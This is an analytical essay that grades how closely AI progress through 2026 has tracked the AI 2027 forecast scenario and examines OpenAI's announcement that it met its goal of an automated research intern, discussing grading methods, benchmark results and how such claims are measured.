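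A scenario like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If twenty independent details each have a 90% chance of coming true, there is only a 12% chance that all of them will. The authors therefore graded how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning equally fast and 50% meaning half as fast.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the pace of the numerical predictions at about 65%. January 2027, when the scenario's rapid acceleration begins, was 21 months away at publication. At 65% of the pace, those months become

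21 / 0.65 ≈ 32,

which moves the start to December 2027, and the same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power to slow, so they give a later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want it to dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason for grouping is sensible, but they chose the method after seeing the data, and it made the scenario look less accurate than the other two would have.

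The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The authors' published graph for METR's 80% time horizon contained an error. The horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model actually implied. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

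The hardest prediction to grade is how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. A controlled trial by METR found that early-2025 tools slowed programmers down, while Anthropic's staff estimated a twofold speed-up in coding in a survey. The forecasters now think the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they had assumed. Their estimate for the end of the year is therefore about the same as their old estimate for the beginning, which looks like almost no progress. According to a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, the low grade came mostly from lowering the starting estimate, not from a slower rate of improvement.

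In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall grade to 70–90%, depending on the metrics and method. The calculation no longer included older predictions, including those on benchmarks for mid-2025. Dropping them makes sense for measuring current speed, but it also removes the SWE-bench miss, so the higher grade alone doesn't show that AI caught up with the scenario.

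They also report other failures. Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, and they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. Lifland also says that his own median for AI that can replace the best programmers was 2030, three years later than in the scenario, so treating AI 2027 as the forecast of all its authors means judging him by a date he considered too early.

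### OpenAI's automated research intern

A company can work towards a target it sets, so reaching the target is only partly a test of foresight. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set two deadlines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026): September 2026 for an AI assistant that works at the level of a research intern, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

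OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It used another AI system to classify its coding agents' work by outcome and by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

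The definition allows for such help, so this doesn't contradict the claim. But the claim is hard to test, because "under human direction" could mean anything from a single instruction at the start to constant correction. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. If many of those were unnoticed failures, the real success rate is lower than the published one. OpenAI calls its methods preliminary.

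OpenAI says its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full workday to the total.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result. Only people who worked for OpenAI could have reported a miss. This doesn't show that the claim is false. In the trial on unpublished NeurIPS questions, AI agents managed the engineering but didn't produce an acceptable paper, which is roughly what one would expect of an intern.

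Money was not the only reason to report fast progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time about the dangers of accelerating AI research. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, and evidence that the acceleration is real strengthens his case. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track their progress in public, which would at least give outsiders figures to compare. OpenAI's announcement sets no limit on how often people may step in before the system stops counting as an automated researcher for the March 2028 goal.
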